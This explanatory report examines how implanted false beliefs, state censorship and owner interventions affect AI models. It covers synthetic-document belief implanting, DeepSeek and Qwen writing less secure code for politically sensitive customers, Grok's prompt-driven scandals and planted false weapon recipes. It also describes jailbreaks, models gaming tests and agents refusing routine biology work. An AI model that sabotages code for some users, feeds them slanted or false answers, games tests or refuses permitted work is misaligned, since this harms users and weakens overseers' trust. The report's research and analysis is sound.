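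The model's beliefs were weaker under pressure. When a user disputed the claim twice and cited authoritative sources, the model kept to it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained with SDF on the single fact kept to it more often than either. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the figure to 55%, but they warn that the reward may partly have taught the model to keep quiet about the field rather than to believe its contents.

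They also looked for internal signs of doubt. While the original model read a false fact, its internal activity pointed towards words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". This signal almost disappeared in the trained model, which suggests something closer to belief than to role-play. The evidence was weaker for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After the same training on documents, it followed the false fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the field in at most 20% of answers, so it was mostly following the prompt.

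Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for research, not for products. But if it worked on stronger models, a company could use it to give one country's users a false history and leave out the false belief for an insurer elsewhere. The method is an early version of the on-demand delusion that Evans and colleagues described.

### The choice between shallow and deep beliefs

Anyone who wants a model to support a falsehood must choose between a shallow belief and a deep one, and both have drawbacks. If the belief is shallow, the model tends to drop it when a user argues or asks it to think again. A government's chatbot could then admit under questioning that the army shelled a town. A deep belief survives this pressure, but it also affects the tasks that depend on it. For example, an AI insurance agent that believes the shelling never happened could misjudge the risk of another war.

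In an example of the second problem, Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, a series of numbers popular with amateur investors. When asked to fix an underperforming trading program, the model proposed building this false theory into it and cited the invented research behind the theory. A trading firm that used the result could lose money even if it never asked about Fibonacci numbers. A model given the belief through a system prompt also used the theory, while a model that had been edited directly suggested the usual Fibonacci price levels but not the false psychology behind them.

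In the formula for a company's annual loss, a deeply implanted false belief raises *q*, the share of tasks on the subject that fail, but does not change *d*, the share of revenue that those tasks bring in. Tasks that involve the trading theory might bring in a good deal of revenue from a bank. Tasks that involve the 1987 shelling may bring in almost none, in which case the company can implant the belief deeply and lose little revenue. The company faces a dilemma only when paying customers rely on the same facts that someone wants to change.

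Models often fail to use an implanted belief that they can state, contrary to another assumption of the dilemma. Højmark and Scheurer found that models could usually recall an implanted claim when asked, but often ignored it in tasks where it mattered. This was one of the biggest obstacles for researchers who wanted the models to act on the claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar result from training a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the model's attitude when it was asked directly about those subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its work on tasks.

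Such a model would suit a propagandist, because it repeats the official account to anyone who asks but doesn't use it when setting insurance premiums. Developers have some control over how much a model uses an implanted claim. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training on paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply it. Højmark and Scheurer got models to use claims more by dropping the marker and writing documents that resembled the eventual task. A company that wanted its model to use a claim less could presumably keep the marker and train on less varied documents. It is less clear whether a model would keep a belief it seldom uses when a determined user argues against it.

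Tests of how deeply a model holds a belief may not predict what happens when a company trains the model again. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used about 56,000 documents to convince Llama 3.3 70B that cheating on programming tests is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model passed the usual tests of belief, including debates. Rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave in unrelated ways (emergent misalignment). Jose and Stastny hoped the new belief would prevent this when they next trained the model on programming problems that rewarded cheating.

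The implanted belief made the models behave worse, the opposite of what was intended. On a combined scale of bad behaviour from 0 to 1, models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while models that had learned to cheat without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Simply telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the problem. In a separate experiment, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked as intended when it linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create new associations fairly predictably but has unpredictable effects when it must override existing ones.

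An implanted belief that interferes with later training is a problem for companies, because they keep training their models and could not easily trace a later fault to that belief. But a belief that cheating is acceptable is about the model's own conduct, so a false date or death toll may not interfere with later training in the same way.

### What researchers have not yet tested

These experiments mostly involve one falsehood at a time. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts into one model for their probes, but the facts were unrelated, and they did not report how the model's performance changed. An official history contains many claims that must agree. Fifty claims about the same war form 1,225 pairs, any of which might conflict, and a model that reasons about the war would often use several claims at once. Contradictions might then expose the falsehoods. The falsehoods might also reinforce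 one another and be harder to remove than a single one. Cao and colleagues changed only one opinion at a time and expect that making several changes about the same person would be harder.

Slocum and colleagues also tested only models far weaker than those companies sell at the end of 2026. They found that implanted beliefs were as strong or stronger in larger models, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and also in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried. They suggest that developers may in future train models to question their own beliefs more effectively. Implanting falsehoods might then fail more often, or the model might detect the conflict and lose time on it.

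The tasks were also short. In the trading example, the model wrote a plan and some code in a single reply and never ran the program on past prices. A real agent might run it, see that the theory predicted nothing and abandon the theory, or it might spend hours adjusting the program to rescue it. Agents now work on tasks that last a day or more, where an implanted belief could hurt performance far more than these tests would show, or less, because the agent has more chances to find out that the belief is wrong.

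## What censorship and owners' interventions have cost released models

The experiments with implanted beliefs used altered models that nobody sells. But some companies have distorted models they released, and outside researchers have checked those models for damage. The best-documented cases are Chinese models, which developers train to follow the government's rules on political content, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

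### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model that often wrote code about as well as the leading Western models of the time. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether the model's code changed when the system prompt included political details unrelated to the programming.

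The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added a type of customer, a political reference, both or neither. One version, for example, asked for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task in 121 configurations, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then rated how vulnerable each program was to attack. It was 91% accurate at identifying which programs were vulnerable on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

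R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a 43% increase, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1's code also became significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government bans.

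Some of the flaws were severe. When asked to write a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the program, handled user input insecurely and produced invalid code, while insisting that it followed "PayPal's best practices". It also built a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administrator's page that had no login check, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. The researchers repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

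In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model's training and not from an output filter.

### How strong the evidence is

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results. The company gave the rate for one very specific customer in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general, and Uren assumes the missing rates were lower. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it gains from an alarming result.

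The numbers partly support his suspicion. Each configuration's rate is based on 250 answers. If the political references had no effect, the rates would still vary by chance around 19%, and the highest of the 120 would typically reach about 25%. The Tibetan figure is only a little higher. Chance could produce even larger swings because the 250 answers come from just 50 tasks, and the five answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing all the politically sensitive configurations with all the others would be much more convincing than one extreme case.

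*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, written by gersonkroiz during a training programme for AI safety researchers, failed to reproduce the study's result. R1 attempted 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a neutral control, and its code was about equally vulnerable in all three cases. A simpler grading method and a separate set of 282 security tests also showed no difference. The triggers did not stop R1 from solving ordinary programming problems either. R1 began to refuse only when the prompt linked the customer to "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

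However, this attempt was too small to settle the matter. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% by the usual statistical standard takes about 410 answers in each condition. In the first test, R1 also wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warns that the method may be at fault. The results are evidence against a very large effect, but the attempt could easily have missed one of the size CrowdStrike reported.

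### Tests of newer models

Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, found a similar pattern in newer models. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares code that four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for a neutral user and for a US government agency. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the customer was the US government. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%. Kimi K2.5, the fourth, showed no increase and performed best overall.

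Booz Allen found no proof that anyone had added the flaws on purpose. It wants the US government to ban Chinese models from official use and has invested in tools for testing them, so it is not neutral. Claude's score fell by 18%, which also complicates the political explanation. Mentioning a government agency can apparently change a model's code even if nobody has trained the model to follow a Chinese party line. The word "government" might prompt one model to take more care and another to write more elaborate code, with more places for mistakes.

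Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from models, ran a fairer test on a small version of Qwen3-Coder by keeping the type of customer the same and changing only the country. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) explains that the model had to build a web service where users log in and store a secret. Hirundo then attacked each working service with ready-made exploits, which is a stricter check than asking another model whether the code looks safe.

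Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. With 190 apps for each customer, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in forty. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than those in the comparison group to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Telling the model to write secure code did not help the American contractor. Its apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, although this comparison used only 70 apps per prompt.

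Hirundo then altered the model's parameters to remove its political alignment and repeated the test. All three gaps disappeared. This result is the best evidence so far that political training caused the insecure code, but it comes from a company that promotes the alteration. Any change that made the model less sensitive to the customer's identity would also have closed the gaps, whatever had caused them.

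Another of Luria's results matters more for the commercial argument. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps about as often as the original. If censorship had damaged the model's programming in general, removing it should have helped. Alibaba had apparently made the model politically acceptable with very little loss of general ability.

Comparisons between companies are consistent with this, though they can't separate the effect of censorship from the effects of differences in computing power, data and skill. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) ranked 11 models in summer 2026 by how securely they write code. GPT-5.5 came first, at 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last, at 50%. But six of the models scored between 50% and 53%, and two Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. Fadilpašić's *AI-generated code is still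 frequently failing security checks* (2026) reports that by late October, Claude and GPT-6 were at the top of a code security leaderboard.

Chinese models can also do well at finding flaws in other people's software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding security flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. The first result would be surprising if political training badly damaged reasoning about software.

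### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests the flaws may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. In the experiment that made the idea well known, researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code.

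In R1, the effect may have spread in the other direction, from politics to code. CrowdStrike raises the possibility that training R1 to follow the party's views taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with something bad. The model may then respond badly to any prompt that contains those words, including requests for code.

The comparison is not exact, because emergent misalignment usually spreads across many subjects, while R1's flaws seem to depend on particular words. There are also simpler explanations. Training that makes a model likely to refuse a request may also make its answers less careful when it doesn't refuse. Or the model may do worse because its training data contains few examples of Tibetan control systems. Researchers could test the last explanation by naming, in the prompt, an equally obscure region that China's government does not care about.

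If CrowdStrike is right, a distortion can have side effects even when it doesn't change a model's knowledge. Training a model to give the official account of Tibet could then make it write worse code for a Tibetan bank, even though the code doesn't depend on any political facts. But these side effects would be limited to work that mentions sensitive words, and most customers never use those words.

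### The facts that censored models still hold

A censored model may never have learned the facts, may have learned falsehoods instead, or may have learned the facts but not state them. The evidence mostly points to the last. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with finished versions trained further as assistants. In the six model families where the comparison worked, only the base models were close to neutral about China. Of the finished models from four Chinese companies, only Alibaba's Qwen was clearly favourable to China.

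This suggests that the slant enters after a model has learned from a broad range of text. But the study can't rule out that the later training only made an existing bias easier to measure.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked directly for the missing facts. They started with 960 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to adjust their methods and tested the models on the other 90. To score the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored OpenAI model and had a Google model check them.

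One censored model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After Casademunt and colleagues trained it further on examples of general honesty, none of which concerned the censored subjects, it revealed 73%. The examples could not have taught it these facts, so it must already have contained them.

Presenting the questions differently also recovered facts, and this worked on much larger models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. No method removed every falsehood. The questions tended to be ones a censored model sometimes answered correctly, so the results don't show how much a model knows about subjects its developer removed entirely from the training data.

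The censored models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own answer and said another model had written it, the model judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as the uncensored OpenAI model did. By the behavioural definition, a model does not believe a claim that it calls false in one setting and repeats in another, so the distortion is mostly in what the models say.

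The censorship was fairly easy to weaken. Ordinary training in following instructions, without any special emphasis on honesty, also made the answers more truthful. A business that adapts a censored model to its own work might therefore weaken the censorship by accident. But training on answers written by DeepSeek made the model less honest, so the effect depends on the examples used.

### When researchers suppress the censorship from inside

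Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied nine open-weight models and proposed that censorship works in three stages. The model detects that a question is politically sensitive, a learned rule determines whether it answers, refuses or changes the framing, and the model then generates the reply. On this account, a developer adds the rule without removing facts from the model.

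To test this, Frank located a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes sensitive questions from ordinary ones and suppressed it in four models. Most answers from three of them were then fully or partly accurate, and none described the wrong event. But the number of fully accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. These three models had seldom refused such questions in English, so there was little censorship to remove.

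The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to confabulate, or make up plausible details. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. It described the wrong event in 39% of its answers, gave the wrong date in another 20%, and was accurate in only 1%.

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. Suppressing the pattern may instead have left the model unable to identify what the question was about. Some of the alterations were strong enough to damage its writing generally, and 19% of its answers were incoherent. Qwen3-8B probably does contain the facts, since Casademunt and colleagues recovered them from related Qwen3 models by other means.

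Changing the language of a question can reveal the same thing without altering the model. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model clearly had the facts, and the language of the question affected whether it gave them.

### Who bears the cost

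A censored model that retains the true facts can still use them in tasks that don't trigger the censorship, so censorship should reduce performance less than implanting a false belief would. None of these studies tested whether censored models use suppressed facts in those tasks, and a model might fail to use them there too.

The insecure code results allow a rough estimate of how much harm a political trigger could do. If one in 10,000 of a company's coding requests mentioned Tibet or a similar subject, and the trigger raised the rate of vulnerable code in those requests by the full 8.2 percentage points CrowdStrike found, the company would get about eight extra vulnerable programs per million requests. The gap between the best and worst models in Veracode's ranking amounts to 180,000 per million. The two tests measure different things, but for most customers the choice of model matters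 far more than the political trigger.

A Uyghur charity that uses the same model could face the extra risk in every request it makes. The distortion harms the groups that the government dislikes, and they supply very little of an AI company's revenue. American defence contractors are richer and can more easily buy another model. Even they might miss the problem if they test each prompt only once, because a single answer is little evidence of how often a model makes mistakes. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* describes testing each prompt once as the default in most companies' purchasing checks.

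DeepSeek may lose more business through politics than through faulty code. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had proposed banning its models from US government devices, used CrowdStrike's study to argue that China's ruling party would use any tool against the United States. Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had already enacted similar bans. Uren thinks the technical findings do not entirely justify LaHood's comments, but expects companies to be wary of DeepSeek anyway because they have plenty of other models to choose from.

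### From refusals to slanted answers

Refusals are easier to notice than slanted answers. An automated test can count refusals, and a customer whose agent stops halfway through a job will probably complain. A slanted answer looks complete, so readers have to know something about the subject to see what is wrong with it.

Frank's results for several generations of Qwen suggest that censorship may be moving in this direction. Each model answered 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and a Google model rated the slant of the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda that denies established facts).

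| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on similar questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. A test that counted only refusals would therefore rate the newest models as the least censored, although their answers were the most slanted.

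This is a trend in only one company's models, and refusals rose before they fell. The rating model may also overstate the slant. It classified 45% of answers as evasive in a related task, where a human classified 16% that way. But human reviewers did confirm the slant, judging 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese to be propaganda, along with 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, though, gave accurate answers 88% of the time and no propaganda. China's rules evidently leave companies some room, at least in models that people download and run themselves.

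Small tests of slant can be misleading. When Frank used eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects more than matching Western ones, by 88 percentage points. With 32 questions, the gap was only 9 points. Of 38 models with usable results, four had a gap of more than 20 points, including Amazon's Nova, an American model.

The same caution applies to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), which tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan. Qwen3 Max failed every question in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's chatbot passed five in Chinese and one in English, and Ko suggests that its developers may have aimed propaganda at foreign readers. But a difference of four questions could easily be chance, and Frank found more slant in Chinese. Ko is also a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, which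 is partly a political judgement.

Commercial pressure could encourage the shift from refusals to slanted answers. A customer gets nothing from an agent that refuses to write a market report because one section concerns Taiwan, but most customers will still find the report useful if the agent writes it with a slanted paragraph about Taiwan. China's technical standard also encourages this shift by limiting how often models may refuse permitted questions. A company that wants to satisfy both its customers and the government therefore has good reason to train its model to give the approved answer rather than refuse.

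### xAI's interventions in Grok

The pressure on Grok came instead from its owner, Elon Musk. He said he wanted Grok to seek the truth, but he also complained publicly when he disagreed with its answers. Grok's answers caused several scandals in 2025, often after a change to its instructions.

| Date | What changed | What followed | What xAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The system prompt told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users found the instruction and published it | Removed it and blamed an employee |
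| May 2025 | An edit to the prompt dictated a response on a political topic | Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Called the edit unauthorised, reversed it and began to publish Grok's prompts |
| Early July 2025 | New instructions encouraged Grok to be blunt and politically incorrect | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Removed the instructions and apologised |
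| Mid-July 2025 | xAI released a new model, Grok 4 | Grok searched for Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions | Changed the prompt |
| November 2025 | No known change to the instructions | Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James | Musk blamed users for manipulating it with their prompts |

In the worst of these episodes, xAI traced the antisemitic posts to instructions that had been active for 16 hours. One instruction was not to worry about offending politically correct people, and another was to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When extremists wrote to Grok, it replied as one of them would. xAI had asked for a general attitude rather than particular claims, and it could not predict how Grok would apply that attitude in thousands of public conversations.

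The May instruction to Grok failed in another way, by affecting replies about subjects it didn't concern, much as models trained on synthetic documents brought up their implanted claims unprompted. Some of Grok's replies even mentioned the instruction. Distortions that rely on a prompt commonly have this weakness, because the prompt is part of the model's input and the model may repeat it.

These episodes embarrassed xAI, but they are weaker evidence of commercial damage than Levitz suggests. The company could reverse its changes within hours or days by editing text, without retraining the model. According to xAI, the code behind the July posts was separate from the underlying language model, so businesses that used the model without that code should not have seen the same behaviour.

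In another case that July, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, as The New York Times later reported, a new version named low birth rates instead. This may not count as a distortion, because the question has no single correct answer, but it shows that an owner can change a politically important answer overnight without making the chatbot behave absurdly.

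The scandals are also a biased sample of interventions. People hear about one that makes a chatbot praise Hitler, but may never hear about one that slightly changes its account of a strike or an election. Alibaba's Qwen models suggest that a company can slant a model's answers without ruining the model. Its developers trained them to give slanted answers on a limited set of subjects, and Western companies still found them useful enough to build products on.

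Musk's aims may have been harder to achieve than Alibaba's. Censoring a list of sensitive subjects leaves most of a model's knowledge alone, while changing its political outlook affects its answers about science, crime, economics and which newspapers to trust. xAI's repeated changes suggest that Grok's answers kept reverting to views Musk disliked. Changing a model's outlook reliably might require much more training, which could do more damage to its performance on other tasks.

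There is little sign so far that political interference has made models' work less reliable. Grok 4.7 cheated at a high rate in Gray Swan's tests, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has no similar history of interference, did even worse. Uren worries instead that Grok's absurd praise of Musk makes it harder to trust answers that bear on Musk's interests. A bank might reasonably avoid using Grok to analyze Tesla, Musk's car company, and still use it to write code.

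## False beliefs installed for safety

Unlike a government or an owner, a safety team that plants a falsehood in a model, such as a wrong recipe for a poison, wants only people who use a jailbreak to see it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals.

### Replacing hazardous knowledge

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time, on machine-written documents that gave false accounts of how to make ricin (a poison), methamphetamine and a Molotov cocktail, and how to break into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level.

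When the researchers asked for help with these subjects, the altered model refused, as the original did. When they used a jailbreak that placed 400 examples ahead of the request, both models answered, and the altered one almost always gave the false version. For example, its recipe for a Molotov cocktail listed orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves.

The altered model's general abilities stayed roughly the same, and training on false accounts of ricin and methamphetamine did not lower its college chemistry test score. But few questions on such a test are closely related to the planted falsehoods, and Wang and colleagues describe their check of nearby harmless subjects as preliminary.

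The training also seems to have weakened the model's refusals a little. Its score on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. A second, automated jailbreak worked on the altered model but failed on the original. The altered model still gave only false information about the four subjects, but an attacker could have gotten accurate information by asking about a subject the training hadn't covered.

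Researchers have also proposed using false beliefs to make a model with harmful goals reveal itself or become easier to monitor.

A larger attempt to plant false biology failed. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had Claude rewrite about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology to contain errors, and mixed the results into the last stage of a model's training. They tested two versions, one with changes that a non-expert would not notice and one with drastic changes. Neither did much to suppress the model's hazardous knowledge, and training on them often raised its score on a test of that knowledge.

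O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it guess multiple-choice answers. They had also altered each document separately, so the errors did not form a coherent false account. Wang and colleagues instead based all their documents on one detailed description of a false world. At the $80 per claim that Slocum and colleagues paid, planting 5,000 falsehoods would cost about $400,000, which a large developer could easily afford. It would be harder to keep the falsehoods consistent with one another and with the true biology that customers need.

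### What refusals cost

The usual alternative to installing false beliefs is refusing dangerous requests, which hinders biologists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task was to produce a protein that the agent could identify as a toxin only by examining an attached file.

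Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often. Filters that react to words such as "pathogen" probably explain much of this. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. Some refusals of routine tasks may be deliberate, because routine research can also have dangerous uses, but a better filter could probably avoid many of them.

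Developers also differ widely in how often their models refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, with refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it ranked only seventh in how often it refused.

Customers notice refusals, and according to Weidener and colleagues, developers now compete openly on how rarely their models refuse legitimate requests. This pressure fits the commercial argument, but comparing refusal rates wouldn't reveal planted errors. A developer who wants its model to refuse less often without helping poisoners might therefore be tempted to plant errors, much as Chinese developers have reason to prefer slanted answers to refusals.

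### What filtering the training data costs

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a small model to score how harmful each document was, removed the most harmful ones, and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage. The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, harmless science, prose or code. When they filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology.

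O'Brien and colleagues removed more, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the team's hazardous biology test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens of training text on the subject.

A vaccine researcher cares more about abilities close to the hazard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured these directly in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn patterns in protein sequences instead of words. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones, then tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations.

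In the largest models, filtering lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory results by an average of 0.12 for viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. The correlation fell by about 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. These two averages are rough because they come from six and nine sets of experiments, but an HIV researcher would probably lose much more accuracy than a flu researcher.

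Maiwald and colleagues restored the performance lost to filtering by training the models further on viral proteins, which cost at most about $80 in computing time. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard for open-weight protein models, but an honest researcher with the right data can also reverse the loss.

More precise methods may do less harm to a model's other abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. This reduced the unwanted ability just as much and did less harm to other abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate knowledge of a subject in a chosen set of parameters and then remove them. In a test on biology, this preserved more general ability than filtering did for the same loss of biological knowledge.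 Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer using this kind of method can keep two versions of the model and give trusted users the complete one.

### A vaccine researcher's agent

Suppose a developer trains a model to believe a false storage temperature for a family of dangerous viruses, so that anyone who uses the model to make a weapon ends up with dead virus. A researcher who works legally with one of these viruses asks an agent built on the model to plan a vaccine trial in hamsters. The agent uses the false temperature in the freezer settings, the instructions to the supplier and the schedule.

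Twelve weeks later, the researcher exposes vaccinated and unvaccinated hamsters to the virus, and neither group falls ill. The $150,000 trial shows nothing about the vaccine. The researcher may blame the supplier or the freezer and repeat the trial at the same temperature.

If the agent had refused to plan the trial, the researcher might have lost an afternoon. They could have looked up the temperature in a manual, tried another model, or applied for access to one with fewer restrictions, as biomedical organisations can with Claude Mythos.

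If a developer had filtered an agent's training data, the agent might not know the temperature, but it could probably use the manual too. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. They suggest that a developer could give trusted users' models access to a database of such material.

A model may keep a planted false belief even after reading a correct source. In one test on ordinary facts, Wang and colleagues took models that had learned a false account of a subject and put a true account in the system prompt. The models then tended to choose the true answer in multiple-choice questions, but their belief in the false one fell much less when they answered in their own words. An agent planning an experiment is doing something more like answering in its own words.

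Nearly all of the harm from the failed trial falls on the researcher, the trial's funder, and patients who wait longer for a vaccine. The developer still gets paid for the tokens the agent used. Work on dangerous viruses also brings in very little of a large AI company's revenue, so the failed trial gives the developer almost no direct financial reason to avoid planting errors.

### Why a hidden error could cost more trust

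Suppose 1,000 laboratories use the agent. If it refused dangerous-looking requests, the extra work might cost each laboratory $2,000 a year, or $2 million in total. Planting the false temperature looks much cheaper because it ruins only one trial, at a cost of $150,000.

Suppose the researcher works out what happened and tells a newspaper. The other 999 laboratories learn that the developer plants errors, but not where they are. If each spends $5,000 a year checking the agent's biology, together they will spend about $5 million a year, more than 30 times the cost of the ruined trial. Some may decide that an agent that needs this much checking isn't worth paying for. A refusal doesn't create this problem, because a laboratory can see which tasks the agent refused and has no new reason to doubt its other work.

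These figures are invented, and real customers might react less strongly. Every model makes mistakes, so a careful laboratory already checks important facts. But developers try to remove ordinary mistakes, whereas here the developer has trained the model to repeat a false claim consistently and perhaps to defend it. Customers outside biology might also wonder what else the developer has decided they shouldn't know.

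The developer could reduce the damage by announcing which subjects contain planted errors. A bank could then ignore the errors, and a vaccine laboratory would know what to check. Poisoners would also learn where the errors are, but they would get less help from the model if they had to check every step elsewhere, so the errors might still be useful.

Keeping a planted error secret from customers could also create legal trouble. It might count as deception under the FTC's draft policy, because the exemption for some safety refusals might not cover it.

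### Whether models would distrust their developers

A model might also find out that its beliefs were altered. Wang and colleagues warn that if developers do this routinely, models may become less willing to trust what people tell them. They urge caution about using the method outside research. They recommend that any developer who uses it in a widely deployed model announce the decision publicly and tell the model that it has been given false beliefs, though not necessarily which ones.

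Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that installing false beliefs in models for safety was broadly a bad idea. He argued that it would set models and developers against each other and make models more paranoid. He also expected the beliefs to be brittle, and compared the models to Soviet party members who could repeat what they read in *Pravda* without truly believing it.

Sam Marks, one of Wang's co-authors, agreed that conflict and paranoia were a concern for widely used models, but thought disclosure would remove most of the danger. He compared disclosure to a virology lecturer announcing on the first day that the course contains some false information, meant to mislead anyone who wants to make a weapon. Most students would still trust the lecturer on other subjects.

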